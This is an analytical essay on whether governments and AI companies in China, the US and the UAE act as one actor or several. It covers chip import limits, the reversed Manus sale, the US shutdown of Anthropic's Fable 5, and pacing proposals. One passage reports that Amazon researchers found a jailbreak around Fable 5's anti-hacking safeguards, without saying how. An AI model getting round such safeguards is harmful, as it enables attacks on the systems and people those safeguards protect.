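In the chip dispute, AI companies and regulators wanted different numbers of chips, so the country was divided. But the reports don't show that the government itself was divided. The planning agency, the industry ministry and the internet regulator all took part at different times, and none of them is known to have blocked what another had approved. The contradictory news in January might reflect a disagreement between agencies, or journalists may have talked to different people before officials had decided.

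For chip imports, an analyst could therefore treat Beijing's regulators as one actor with two goals, much as the EU researchers treated the European Commission, and treat each large AI company as a separate actor.

The figures also allow a rough estimate of the regulators' weight. Suppose they wanted no imports, ByteDance wanted 200,000 chips, and the outcome was the weighted mean of the two positions. An outcome of 10,000 would mean that regulators had 95% of the weight. If regulators had wanted to admit 10,000, their weight would be 100%. On either assumption, an analyst who gave the two sides equal weight would have expected about 100,000 chips, about ten times too many.

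That weight applies to imported chips. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also rent computing power from data centres in countries such as Singapore that could buy advanced American chips without a licence. Washington then restricted this practice, closing off one way to avoid both governments' limits. A company that could rent chips abroad had less reason to fight its own regulators over imports, so its obedience in the H200 dispute may be weaker evidence of the state's power than it appears from the numbers. Renting also reduced what the state gave up by limiting imports.

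### What the models predict about Manus

Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. In 2025 its founders moved its headquarters from China to Singapore, which made it easier to take Western investment, and at the end of the year they sold the company to Meta for about $2 billion.

Modeling China as a single actor leads to opposite predictions about the Manus sale, depending on what goal we assume China has. If it wanted above all to keep AI expertise away from its main rival, it wouldn't have let Manus leave, let alone be sold to an American company. But it might have been content to see the founders make money if it cared mostly about using AI at home, since a foreign owner wouldn't stop Chinese companies from building similar products.

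A several-actor model predicts that the founders will sell if a buyer offers enough. If the state has little power to overrule them, the sale stands. If it has a lot of power but officials dislike using it, they step in only for companies they consider important, and only after the founders have acted.

### How the sale came undone

The Decoder reports that Chinese officials were reviewing the deal by early January 2026 out of concern that China would lose AI expertise. They reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving China. In April the government ordered the parties to undo the sale, and they had done so by August.

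People on both sides of the argument about China can cite the Manus case. In January it looked like strong evidence for the several-actor model, because Manus's Chinese founders had moved the AI company out of the country and sold it to Meta, an American rival. In August it looked like evidence for the single-actor model, because Meta no longer owned Manus and the state had what it wanted. The founders' interests did differ from the state's, but the state prevailed.

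The best fit is the several-actor model in which one actor has strong power to overrule the others but loses something by using it, because only this version predicts both the sale and its reversal. A unified country that wanted to keep Manus would not have allowed the sale in the first place. But a single-actor model with the right goal would have been simpler and good enough for predicting only who would own Manus at the end of 2026.

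The several-actor model is more useful for other questions. Meta had to decide whether to make an offer, and a model in which China never sells AI companies would have implied that Manus was not for sale. Meta's engineers may also have learned something from Manus in the months before the reversal, and the parties cannot return knowledge as completely as shares and money.

### Why the founders tried

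The subordinate in Jo's model knows how much the boss will tolerate and goes exactly that far, so the boss never has to overrule anyone. When a government publicly overrules a company, then, the company either misjudged the government or took a gamble.

The founders of Manus could have misjudged Beijing in at least two ways. They may have thought that officials wouldn't care about a company that made agents instead of frontier models, or that a company headquartered in Singapore was beyond the reach of Chinese regulators. If they thought the latter, they overlooked founders' ties to China. A company can change its address in a few months, but its founders often still have relatives, colleagues and property in China, and officials can act against a founder who visits.

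Selling could also have been a reasonable gamble. Suppose, for illustration, that the founders valued the sale at $2 billion, keeping the company at $1 billion, and having the sale undone at $0.8 billion because of the disruption. Selling would then be worth trying if the sale had more than a one in six chance of standing. If they had known that officials might stop them from leaving China, and valued that outcome at only $0.2 billion, the sale would have needed more than a four in nine chance of standing.

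The outcome is useful to the state partly because future founders can learn from it. Some won't seek American buyers. Others may leave China before they have a product worth reviewing, and start with foreign employees and customers. Their leaving would make the state look more powerful than it is, because officials would have fewer sales to block but would still lose the companies.

The outcome doesn't show which of the state's powers mattered most. Officials had legal authority over technology developed in China, and they could keep the founders in the country. They may also have had some influence over Meta, which earns advertising revenue from Chinese exporters. An analyst trying to predict whether Beijing could reverse another company's sale would need to know which of these powers it could use again. The sale might be much harder to reverse if the founders had all settled abroad and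 the buyer did no business in China.

### Three descriptions of Chinese policymaking

Political scientists have argued over how united the Chinese state is since long before AI became a priority. In the 1980s Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg studied how China made energy policy, and their work led to a view called fragmented authoritarianism, which holds that Chinese policy emerges from bargaining among agencies and localities, even though no one can vote the Party out. One reason is that a province and a central ministry have the same rank, so neither can give the other a binding order. When they disagree, they have to compromise or take the dispute to someone higher up. Top leaders can settle any one dispute, but they don't have time to settle them all.

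Bartley argues that the Party's drive for national security weakens this pattern. When leaders treat an issue as a matter of security, orders from the centre replace bargaining, because an agency finds it harder to defend its industry's interests and a province that wants an exception can seem disloyal.

Both disputes fit Bartley's argument better than the older view. Nobody has reported that a city or province helped its local AI companies get around the limits on the H200, or that a ministry saved the sale of Manus. Bargaining between agencies might have produced the compromise in July, but so might a single agency trying to serve two goals. However, Bartley's argument is most likely to hold in disputes like these, in which American companies stood to gain influence over Chinese technology, so the two disputes are weaker evidence about the rest of AI policy, where provinces still back rival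 companies.

Haiqing Yu's term "managed pluralism" describes a position between these two views, in which China has many actors with their own aims and the state decides how far they can go. The term fits both disputes well. Alibaba and ByteDance could ask for chips, negotiate quantities and order other products, but the planning agency decided what could be imported. The founders of Manus could start a company, raise foreign money and move abroad, but the state intervened when they tried to sell to Meta.

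But almost any event could count as managed pluralism unless someone says in advance where the limits are. Both disputes fit the guess that officials will step in when chips, technology or founders cross the border, and mostly stay out when companies compete inside it. China's AI price war supports this guess, since Beijing's campaign against excessive competition didn't stop DeepSeek's latest price cut. Regulators can stop things at a border more easily than they can keep companies from changing their prices.

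It would count against the guess if officials let a Chinese lab with valuable technology sell itself to an American company, or if they forced large AI companies to raise their prices or pool their chips. Pooled chips would also be much stronger evidence of a unified national effort than a blocked sale, because a government that can block a sale may still be unable to make a company share a research plan or an expensive data centre with its competitors.

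### Why two disputes can't show how often the state prevails

Officials got most of what they wanted in both disputes, but two cases are too few to show how often the state prevails, even if they were a random sample. A government that won only half of its disputes with companies would win two in a row a quarter of the time, and one that won 22% of them would do so about 5% of the time.

The two disputes are not a random sample, because both involved famous American companies and made international news. Suppose that Chinese regulators and AI companies have 100 disputes in a year, and that regulators win 40 of them. Journalists hear about half of the regulators' victories, which involve cancelled deals and stranded cargo. They hear about only one in 20 of the companies' victories, because a regulator who gives way often does nothing. The public record would then show 20 victories for regulators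 and three for companies, so regulators would seem to win 87% of the time instead of 40%.

The opposite error is also possible, because a company that expects to lose may give in before anyone notices a disagreement. For example, a lab might switch to Huawei's chips because it assumes officials will refuse its request for Nvidia's. The lab has then obeyed the state without a dispute, but an outsider might think it simply preferred Huawei. If many companies behave this way, the state is more powerful than its record in open disputes suggests. Nobody knows which of the two errors is larger.

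The number of victories also depends on how a victory is defined. Officials kept out most of the H200s, but they let in more than they had intended in January, and some buyers got chips without permission. Judged against what officials said on 13 January, the July decision was a partial win for the companies. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) mentions an August filing in which Nvidia told investors that the Chinese government had restricted sales of some H200 products. The filing confirms that the limits had an effect, but not how many chips officials would ideally have admitted.

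Complete lists of decisions, including routine ones, would be better evidence. If the planning agency published every application to import H200s, with the number requested and the number approved, researchers could calculate what share of their requests companies usually get. They could also try to list every foreign purchase of an AI company with Chinese founders since 2023 and check how many the government reviewed, changed or blocked. The purchases that officials left alone would matter as much as the Manus case, and researchers could find many of them in company announcements without the government's help.

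## Disputes between governments and AI companies outside China

The Nvidia chips that Beijing kept off the mainland had first needed US export permission, and Americans also fought over whether to grant it. Two more American disputes came in 2026. In June the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and in November Anthropic chose to delay training its next model. In the United Arab Emirates, by contrast, one member of the ruling family chairs both the country's main AI company and its AI investment fund.

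### Who let the H200 go

In December 2025, President Trump decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. The decision suited both Nvidia, which wanted the revenue, and the White House, which wanted a share of that revenue and wanted Chinese buyers to rely on American technology.

Other American companies wanted the opposite. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for tighter chip controls in 2025, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly rebuked him for it, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025). Amazon and Microsoft, both large buyers of Nvidia's chips, backed a bill that would have made chipmakers serve American buyers first. The Senate included the bill in its version of the annual defence act in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final text. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act, which would let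 Congress block sales of advanced chips to China much as it can block arms sales.

Trump prevailed anyway because Congress had already given the executive branch the power to license exports, so his officials could approve the chips without a vote. Opponents needed a new law, and a two-thirds vote in both chambers if Trump vetoed it. In late November 2026, Amodei was still asking Congress to pass the AI Overwatch Act and two other chip bills, as the blogger thezvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

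A single-actor model gets this decision right if the analyst treats the president's goals as America's. But an analyst in November 2025 would more likely have inferred America's goal from three years of chip controls and predicted that the ban would stay. Revising the goal after the announcement would make the model fit the decision, but only in hindsight. A several-actor model would at least have led the analyst to look at the people trying to change Trump's mind, among whom Nvidia had the most to gain.

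Modeling the United States as several actors would also have suggested that the policy might not last. The critics kept their seats and votes, and a congressional committee published data on how many chips officials had licensed. In November 2026, the US government tightened Chinese access to advanced chips again, and Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 during a political dispute over its business in China. A single decision-maker was enough to explain the announcement, but explaining the events of the following year requires several, including the Chinese regulators who had kept most of the chips out.

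### Nineteen days without Fable

White House officials argued in the spring of 2026 about how far to control AI models at home. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, suggested a licensing system like the one for new medicines, but the technology industry and other parts of the White House opposed it, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. The White House then cancelled the signing of a milder order hours before the ceremony. Lawfare attributes the cancellation to phone calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. They objected most loudly that the order would slow American developers in the race with China.

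The order that Trump signed on 2 June asked companies to share their most advanced models with the government up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in the draft. Sharing was voluntary, and the order expressly did not authorise a licensing requirement. Events over the next five weeks suggested that the industry had not won, though an analyst could reasonably have concluded from these terms that it had.

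| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards against hacking |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive told the treasury secretary about a way round those safeguards |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off |
| 26 June | The department let some trusted partners back in, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small vetted group |
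| 1 July | Fable 5 returned worldwide |
| 8 July | The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the complaint came from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Amazon was testing Fable when its researchers found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, and it told Anthropic. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, then happened to mention the problem on a call with White House officials about something else, and they sent him to Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, including those from other labs. The Decoder reports that five other companies also raised concerns.

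Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 that Friday afternoon, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter barred foreign nationals anywhere from using either model. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the ban covered some of Anthropic's own staff. The company couldn't check its users' nationalities, so it had switched the models off for everyone by 10 p.m. When Amodei called Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and told him the letter would have this effect, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

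The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that officials had never before suggested that exporting Fable was a security threat. A White House official said officials had begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate. Both accounts could be true if all of those hours were on Friday.

A single actor whose main goal was to win an AI race would be unlikely to have switched off its country's best public model. One that put security first might have done so. But Anthropic found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could detect the same flaws, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. If the capability alone had alarmed officials, they would have had reason to restrict those models too, but they left them on sale.

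Officials treated Anthropic differently partly because of its history with particular offices. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models control autonomous weapons or carry out mass domestic surveillance. The Commerce Department, by contrast, had an agreement with Anthropic to test its models before release, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Security officials had lost trust in Anthropic when it gave about 50 more organisations access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecoms company they suspected of links to China.

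An analyst who knew all this and used a several-actor model could have estimated a higher risk of government action than the text of the 2 June order implied. Nobody could have predicted the date, because it depended on a remark in a call about another subject.

Imposing the restrictions also took fewer people than lifting them. Lutnick acted at Trump's direction, Axios reports. The government's AI testing centre and the National Security Agency then rejected Anthropic's first fixes, and various agency heads had to approve the later ones. This approval process is close to Csaszar and Eklund's unanimity rule. If four agencies each had an independent 80% chance of accepting a fix, all four would accept it only 41% of the time. A government can therefore look decisive when it imposes a ban but divided when it tries to lift it, even if its members' goals stay the same.

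Under the settlement, Fable 5 became available again, and Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models in a letter dated 30 June, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In return, the Atlantic Council reports, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations.

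### A rival that didn't need an order

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6 but held back at the White House's request, according to a Politico report in PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. On 26 June, with Fable still offline, OpenAI gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news". According to RANE (2026), the company said it didn't believe such a process should become the long-term default.

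OpenAI behaved much like the subordinate in Jo's model, who stays within what the boss will tolerate. The order against Anthropic had already shown roughly what the government would tolerate.

Complying delayed OpenAI's broad launch by 12 days. Refusing might have brought a shutdown like Anthropic's, which lasted 19 days. If OpenAI had foreseen both numbers and cared only about lost days, refusing would have been the better choice unless the chance of a shutdown was above 12/19, or 63%. But pulling a product from customers who already rely on it is worse than launching late. If each day of shutdown did twice as much harm as a day of delay, complying would have been better at any chance above 32%. After Anthropic's shutdown, an executive could easily have put the chance higher than that.

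Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) that the government had gained the power to license AI models without Congress granting it. He made the argument again that October in Lawfare, in *The Many Open Questions*, when officials still hadn't published the framework Trump's order called for. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, also finds that the process has no legal basis and rests on official pressure and the labs' likely calculation that resisting would be worse for them than complying.

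"Licensing" fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6, since OpenAI asked, waited and launched once officials agreed, but it may not describe a lasting system. Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop any mandatory permit scheme without a plausible basis in statute. A request gives courts much less to stop, so the arrangement is harder to challenge but also easier for a future company to ignore.

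### One company slows down

In June a government held back a company that wanted to go faster, but that autumn the company was the more cautious of the two. When Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down, Trump said the dangers Amodei described "won't happen" and stressed the need to stay ahead of China, according to The Indian Express' *Let AI safety catch up*. Altman and Elon Musk backed Amodei. So the heads of three competing labs publicly favored a slower race than their president did, although his White House also produced that month's accord on safety controls.

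On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it against theft. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he said no incident had prompted the decision and that the delay would continue if safety progress fell short by January.

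Outsiders can't check the original date, as the sceptical blog Tech Trenches complains in *Same Song, New Ticker*. But the post accepts that there was a real delay, noting that Anthropic had disclosed one of "more than a month" in the October filing for its share offering, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

How much the company gave up is harder to judge. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but they joined a set of global indexes that same day, which forced index funds to buy them. The company had released new versions of Fable and Mythos three weeks earlier, so the products it was selling weren't affected.

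The six-week delay probably had little effect on when dangerous AI will arrive. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5% to 7% of its length, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is so small because Anthropic's researchers keep working while the training run is delayed, and can use what they learn when it starts.

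Another promise in Amodei's essay could matter more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Lifland estimates that applying this rule throughout the time AI is speeding up its own development would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

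Even if a delay set Anthropic back a full six weeks, it could set the United States back by less. Suppose Anthropic had been on track to build the country's best model, and an American rival was due to finish an equally good one three weeks later. The country would get a model of that quality only three weeks late. If the rival was due to finish first, the country would not be delayed at all. By Amodei's account, the leading American labs are usually within a few months of each other, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks is therefore a large part of a typical lead over OpenAI, but only about an eighth to a quarter of a six-to-12-month lead over China.

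For the same reason, the delay is weak evidence about whether the United States as a whole is racing. Nobody with authority over the whole country decided on it, and other American labs were free to continue or, as in Gan's model, to slow down only partway. Someone who treats the United States as one actor might mistake the delay for a national slowdown.

The delay is better evidence about who decides how fast AI development goes. Trump wanted the United States to keep its lead, and Anthropic put off a training run without asking him. Its new shareholders couldn't have stopped it either, because they don't choose most of the directors. To account for this decision, a model of the United States has to include Anthropic as a separate actor whose leaders' beliefs about risk matter as much as their interest in profit.

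Amodei doesn't want companies to keep all of this power. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposes a law covering risk assessments, outside testing and the pace of development. He thinks the government should be able to block training runs as well as releases, under a defined process. Anthropic had said much the same on the night it switched off Fable, when it objected to how the government had acted but not to the idea that the government could block a model.

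### One family in Abu Dhabi

Officials, founders and investors were mostly different people in the United States disputes, but in Abu Dhabi, the largest and richest of the seven emirates of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the same person holds more than one of these roles. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, Mohamed bin Zayed.

| Body | What it does | Chair | Who owns or founded it |
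|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | Develops AI and builds data centres | Sheikh Tahnoon | Shareholders include Mubadala, Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake |
| MGX | Invests in AI companies, chips and data centres | Sheikh Tahnoon | Founded in 2024 by Mubadala and G42 |
| Mubadala | Invests state money | Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, another brother | Government of Abu Dhabi |

A single-actor model fits this arrangement better than it fits China or the United States. Tahnoon would rarely have to overrule G42, because he chairs it. MGX also does not need the long chain of intermediate funds through which a Chinese ministry's money reaches a startup. If Abu Dhabi's rulers decide to build a data centre, an analyst can expect the company to cooperate and the money and permits to follow.

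The chips, however, come from the United States. In 2023 the US government extended its controls on advanced chips to much of the Middle East, partly out of concern that the chips would end up in China. G42 had close ties with Chinese suppliers at the time. That December its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said it would phase out Chinese hardware to keep its American partners. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board.

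A model based only on the rulers' wishes would have predicted this wrongly. The rulers had good reason to buy from both countries, and nobody inside the Emirates forced them to choose, but the US government had the power to overrule them.

The US government was divided and slow. In May 2025 Trump visited Abu Dhabi, where the two governments announced a campus of AI data centres with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. Six months passed before the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 processors. A forecast of G42's computing power in 2026 therefore depended more on understanding American officials than Emirati ones.

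MGX's investments are also hard to explain with one national goal. It has put money into OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI, which compete with each other and, to some extent, with whatever G42 builds. A single actor could sensibly do this if it wanted financial returns and good relations with Washington as well as its own AI. But minority stakes don't let Tahnoon control those labs. The Emirates may be close to a single actor at home and still be a customer and minor shareholder in the wider race.

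Members of the family may also disagree with each other. Two brothers chair the three bodies in the table, and outsiders seldom learn what they argue about. An Emirati dispute might leave no public record, whereas American disputes produce lawsuits, leaks and committee votes, so the UAE may look more united than it is.

### How the power to overrule differs

The American government got its way in three of these disputes, but its powers and the consequences of using them were different each time.

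| Dispute | Legal basis | Speed | Cost to the government | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House against critics of H200 sales | Licensing powers that Congress had delegated | About ten Chinese buyers had licences within six months | A long fight with Congress | New limits on chips for China after 11 months |
| Commerce Department against Anthropic | Export controls, used in a way that lawyers dispute | Under five hours from letter to shutdown | Distrust among allies and customers | Withdrawn after 18 days, with conditions |
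| White House against OpenAI | None needed for a request | Before the launch | Some of the same distrust | Broad launch cleared after 12 days |

The fastest intervention had one of the weakest legal bases. The Commerce Department reportedly relied on controls meant for military and intelligence uses, and it never published its letter, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Doubts about the letter's legality were of little help to Anthropic that evening, and a company with its best product offline may gain more from settling in three weeks than from winning in court much later. Anthropic's lawsuit over the Pentagon's supply-chain label, which dates from March, was still going on when Fable returned.

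The shutdown gave foreign customers a reason to doubt that they could rely on American AI. At the G7 summit that June, President Macron of France warned of the damage if the United States could cut off access from one day to the next. Customers could turn instead to a strong model that the Chinese lab Z.ai had just released, which anyone could download and run without the US government's permission. It is not known how many switched because of Fable. But if a government uses this power often, fewer foreigners will depend on the models it can switch off.

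China's officials took far longer, about seven months, to reverse the sale of Manus to Meta. Undoing a sale is harder than switching off a service, so the comparison doesn't prove that Washington is stronger. But it is a reason not to assume that an authoritarian government acts at once while a democratic one must wait for its courts and legislature. Trump's officials bypassed Congress on chips and models by using powers that earlier Congresses had granted for other purposes.

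A government's chance of getting its way also depends on whether it wants to stop something or start it. Officials in Washington and Beijing stopped a model release, a company sale and most of a chip trade. Making a lab train a better model sooner is harder, because its researchers have to cooperate and can leave. Presidents have some legal powers to direct American industry in an emergency, but there is no sign that Trump tried to use them to speed up Anthropic's next model.

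## How governments misjudge the unity of their rivals

Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, proposed that governments tend to see other states' behaviour as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than it is.

Jervis mainly blamed unfamiliarity. Officials know that their own policies come out of bargaining, misunderstandings and subordinates who ignore instructions. But they see only a foreign government's finished policies, and find it simpler to look for a plan behind them, even though they know that a plan wouldn't explain their own country's policies. They also get most of their information from the other country's foreign ministry, so they tend to mistake its position for the whole government's.

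In the late 1880s, the American and German governments were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents on the islands kept provoking each other. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were obeying instructions and that the other's were carrying out official policy, so each grew more suspicious. In 1918 the Allies wrongly believed that Japan was ready to act in Siberia without American consent, because their ambassadors had talked mostly with the Japanese foreign minister, who belonged to a minority that favoured doing so.

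Jervis used these cases to illustrate two related mistakes: overlooking that agents may act without instructions, and taking a foreign minister's view for the whole government's. Either mistake can make a rival look more united than it is, but two chosen cases can't show how often that happens. Jervis's stronger evidence for the hypothesis about unity itself comes from American politics. Democrats and Republicans in the House of Representatives each tended to see the other party as more disciplined and united than their own, and they can't both have been right. To test the hypothesis properly, historians would have to compare officials' beliefs about a rival with the rival's archives, and include governments that underestimated a rival's unity.

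In *What Were They Thinking?*, teaching notes on the causes of war, Van Evera lists Jervis's hypothesis among several from psychology and asks students to think of non-psychological explanations for such errors. One possible explanation is that governments hide their disagreements from foreigners. Van Evera also lists the hypothesis that people exaggerate how much they have in common with members of their own group. If they do, officials may also overestimate their own country's unity, as both governments did over Samoa.

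### Six American beliefs about Chinese AI

Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China the United States would need before it could comfortably slow AI development. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies they favoured implied that a larger lead was always better. Qian's December 2026 essay attributes this partly to six popular beliefs about Chinese advantages. Three concern inputs to AI (talent, electricity and data), and three concern what happens to finished models (commercialisation, diffusion and the use of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run).

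Qian says that Americans who worry about talent cite selective examples of prominent researchers who returned to China, such as Moonshot's Yang Zhilin. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, and Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of what American labs do. But the retention figure leaves out people who never moved to the United States. More than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their undergraduate degrees in China, and 80,000 Hours reports that more and more of them are staying there to work.

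Qian complains that people mistake electricity, a resource, for a useful capability. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and no amount of power can replace missing chips.

The belief that China has an advantage in data comes partly from assuming that Beijing has already achieved what it wants to achieve. Beijing treats data as a strategic asset, but the Chinese industry that supplies specialised training data is at an early stage, and Chinese labs still buy such data from elsewhere. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and the companies that own platforms such as WeChat have little incentive to share data with each other. Chinese and American labs therefore start by training on much the same Western web pages.

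Most of Qian's corrections concern China's capabilities, but the one about data also concerns how unified the country is. A national total is an advantage only if somebody can use all of it. Anyone who compares two countries' total data or computing power assumes, perhaps without noticing, that each country can pool what it has.

*Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) argues that Americans misread Beijing's capabilities when they say that slowing down would let China win. The title refers to the late 1950s, when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles.

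Qian thinks anxiety about losing leads people to believe evidence that confirms their fear. This differs from Jervis's explanation and might call for a different remedy. Better reporting on Chinese labs should correct errors that come from unfamiliarity, but anxious readers might remember only the alarming parts. Qian's evidence comes from familiar arguments and conversations in Washington, so it doesn't show how common either problem is among policymakers.

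### What Amodei's argument needs

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps for slowing AI development. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead, so he wanted to make the lead as large as possible. In an earlier ChinaTalk interview, he called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down.

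Anthropic often describes China as one actor. In a May 2026 policy paper, the company urged democracies not to make it easier for "the CCP to catch up". ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compared the company's views on China to religious dogma and accused it of being unwilling to consider contrary evidence.

But Amodei's argument needs only one Chinese project that is capable enough to overtake and wouldn't stop, so it doesn't depend on China being united. Treating China as several labs can even strengthen the argument. If four labs each had an independent 40% chance of carrying on at full speed while democracies slowed down, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did. If one body decided for all four, with the same 40% chance of carrying on, the chance would be only 40%.

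Unity matters more for how fast the Chinese project could go. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the American advantage in computing power at nine to one, and considers the objection that China might pool its computing power when the United States couldn't. If, for illustration, four American labs shared nine units equally and five Chinese labs shared one, each American lab would have about 11 times as much computing power as each Chinese lab. If China pooled its share, each American lab would have only 2.25 times as much as the single Chinese project.

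The Chinese project would also have to keep up its speed with less American work to learn from. ChinaTalk points out that, besides using distillation, Chinese labs save money by copying methods that American labs have proven and by buying training data after its price has fallen. It concludes that restricting American labs' computing power or research methods would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it.

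How much the Chinese state matters depends on the danger in question. A reckless private lab could lose control of a powerful AI without the state's involvement. But an authoritarian government can use that AI to dominate others only if it can take it over. For that, Beijing needs the power to overrule one company at one moment, not years of coordination. It could leave DeepSeek alone until the company had built something decisive, and then step in.

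In his November essay, Amodei still wanted the United States to seek to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. This third step of his plan requires China to be more unified than his warning does. The warning is right if one capable Chinese lab would carry on, but an agreement works only if Beijing can restrain every capable lab in China.

### When analysts assume too much unity

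On 16 July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a coding leaderboard within a day. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai the next day, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, as The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) recounts. The conference takes place every year, and a company could choose that week for the publicity without any instruction from Beijing, so the timing alone does not show that the two events were coordinated.

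Beijing's position on open models was less settled in the summer of 2026 than *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) suggests. It presents cheap open models as the result of a national strategy that begins with central control over where data centres go. That strategy may exist, but *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that China hasn't yet decided how to balance openness with security and control. Webster notes that some observers treated one line of Xi's speech as final, although Xi also called for security and control. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, the planning ministry tied the sharing of open models to compliance systems, and the standards body began drafting rules for their release.

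Mistaking a company's launch for state strategy can lead a foreign government to choose the wrong remedy. If Beijing had ordered Moonshot to release its model, Washington could try to bargain with Beijing over future releases. If Moonshot was mainly trying to win users, Washington might do better to help American companies offer cheap open models. If it bargained with Beijing instead, it might waste a concession on stopping releases that Beijing hadn't ordered.

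Analysts can also wrongly expect a government's promise to bind every lab. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual one. Treating China as one party makes sense when negotiating such a deal, because its government would have to sign, but compliance would also depend on individual labs. Suppose that Beijing signed sincerely but one lab kept training in secret, on chips obtained through intermediaries, as some Chinese buyers obtained H200s. American officials who assumed that every lab obeys Beijing would take this for official cheating, much as Washington and Berlin misread each other's agents in Samoa. They might then abandon a deal that Beijing was trying to enforce. Inspections of individual labs and a procedure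 for reporting violations would make that less likely.

Chinese commentators can make a similar mistake about Americans. After Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed Amodei's call, the state newspaper China Daily described it as "a coordinated play" to hold China back, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes a passage in which the Global Times, another state newspaper, linked the call to "Washington's monopolistic hegemony".

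Yet President Trump opposed the slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). The Chinese newspapers were still partly right. Although Trump and Amodei disagree about the slowdown, NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* points out that they agree China shouldn't catch up.

If Chinese officials shared the newspapers' view, they might dismiss a sincere American offer to slow down as a trick. But state newspapers write to persuade, and foreigners who assume these articles reveal officials' private views may themselves overestimate China's unity. The same China Daily article called for cooperation on risks that neither country can manage alone.

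### When analysts assume too little unity

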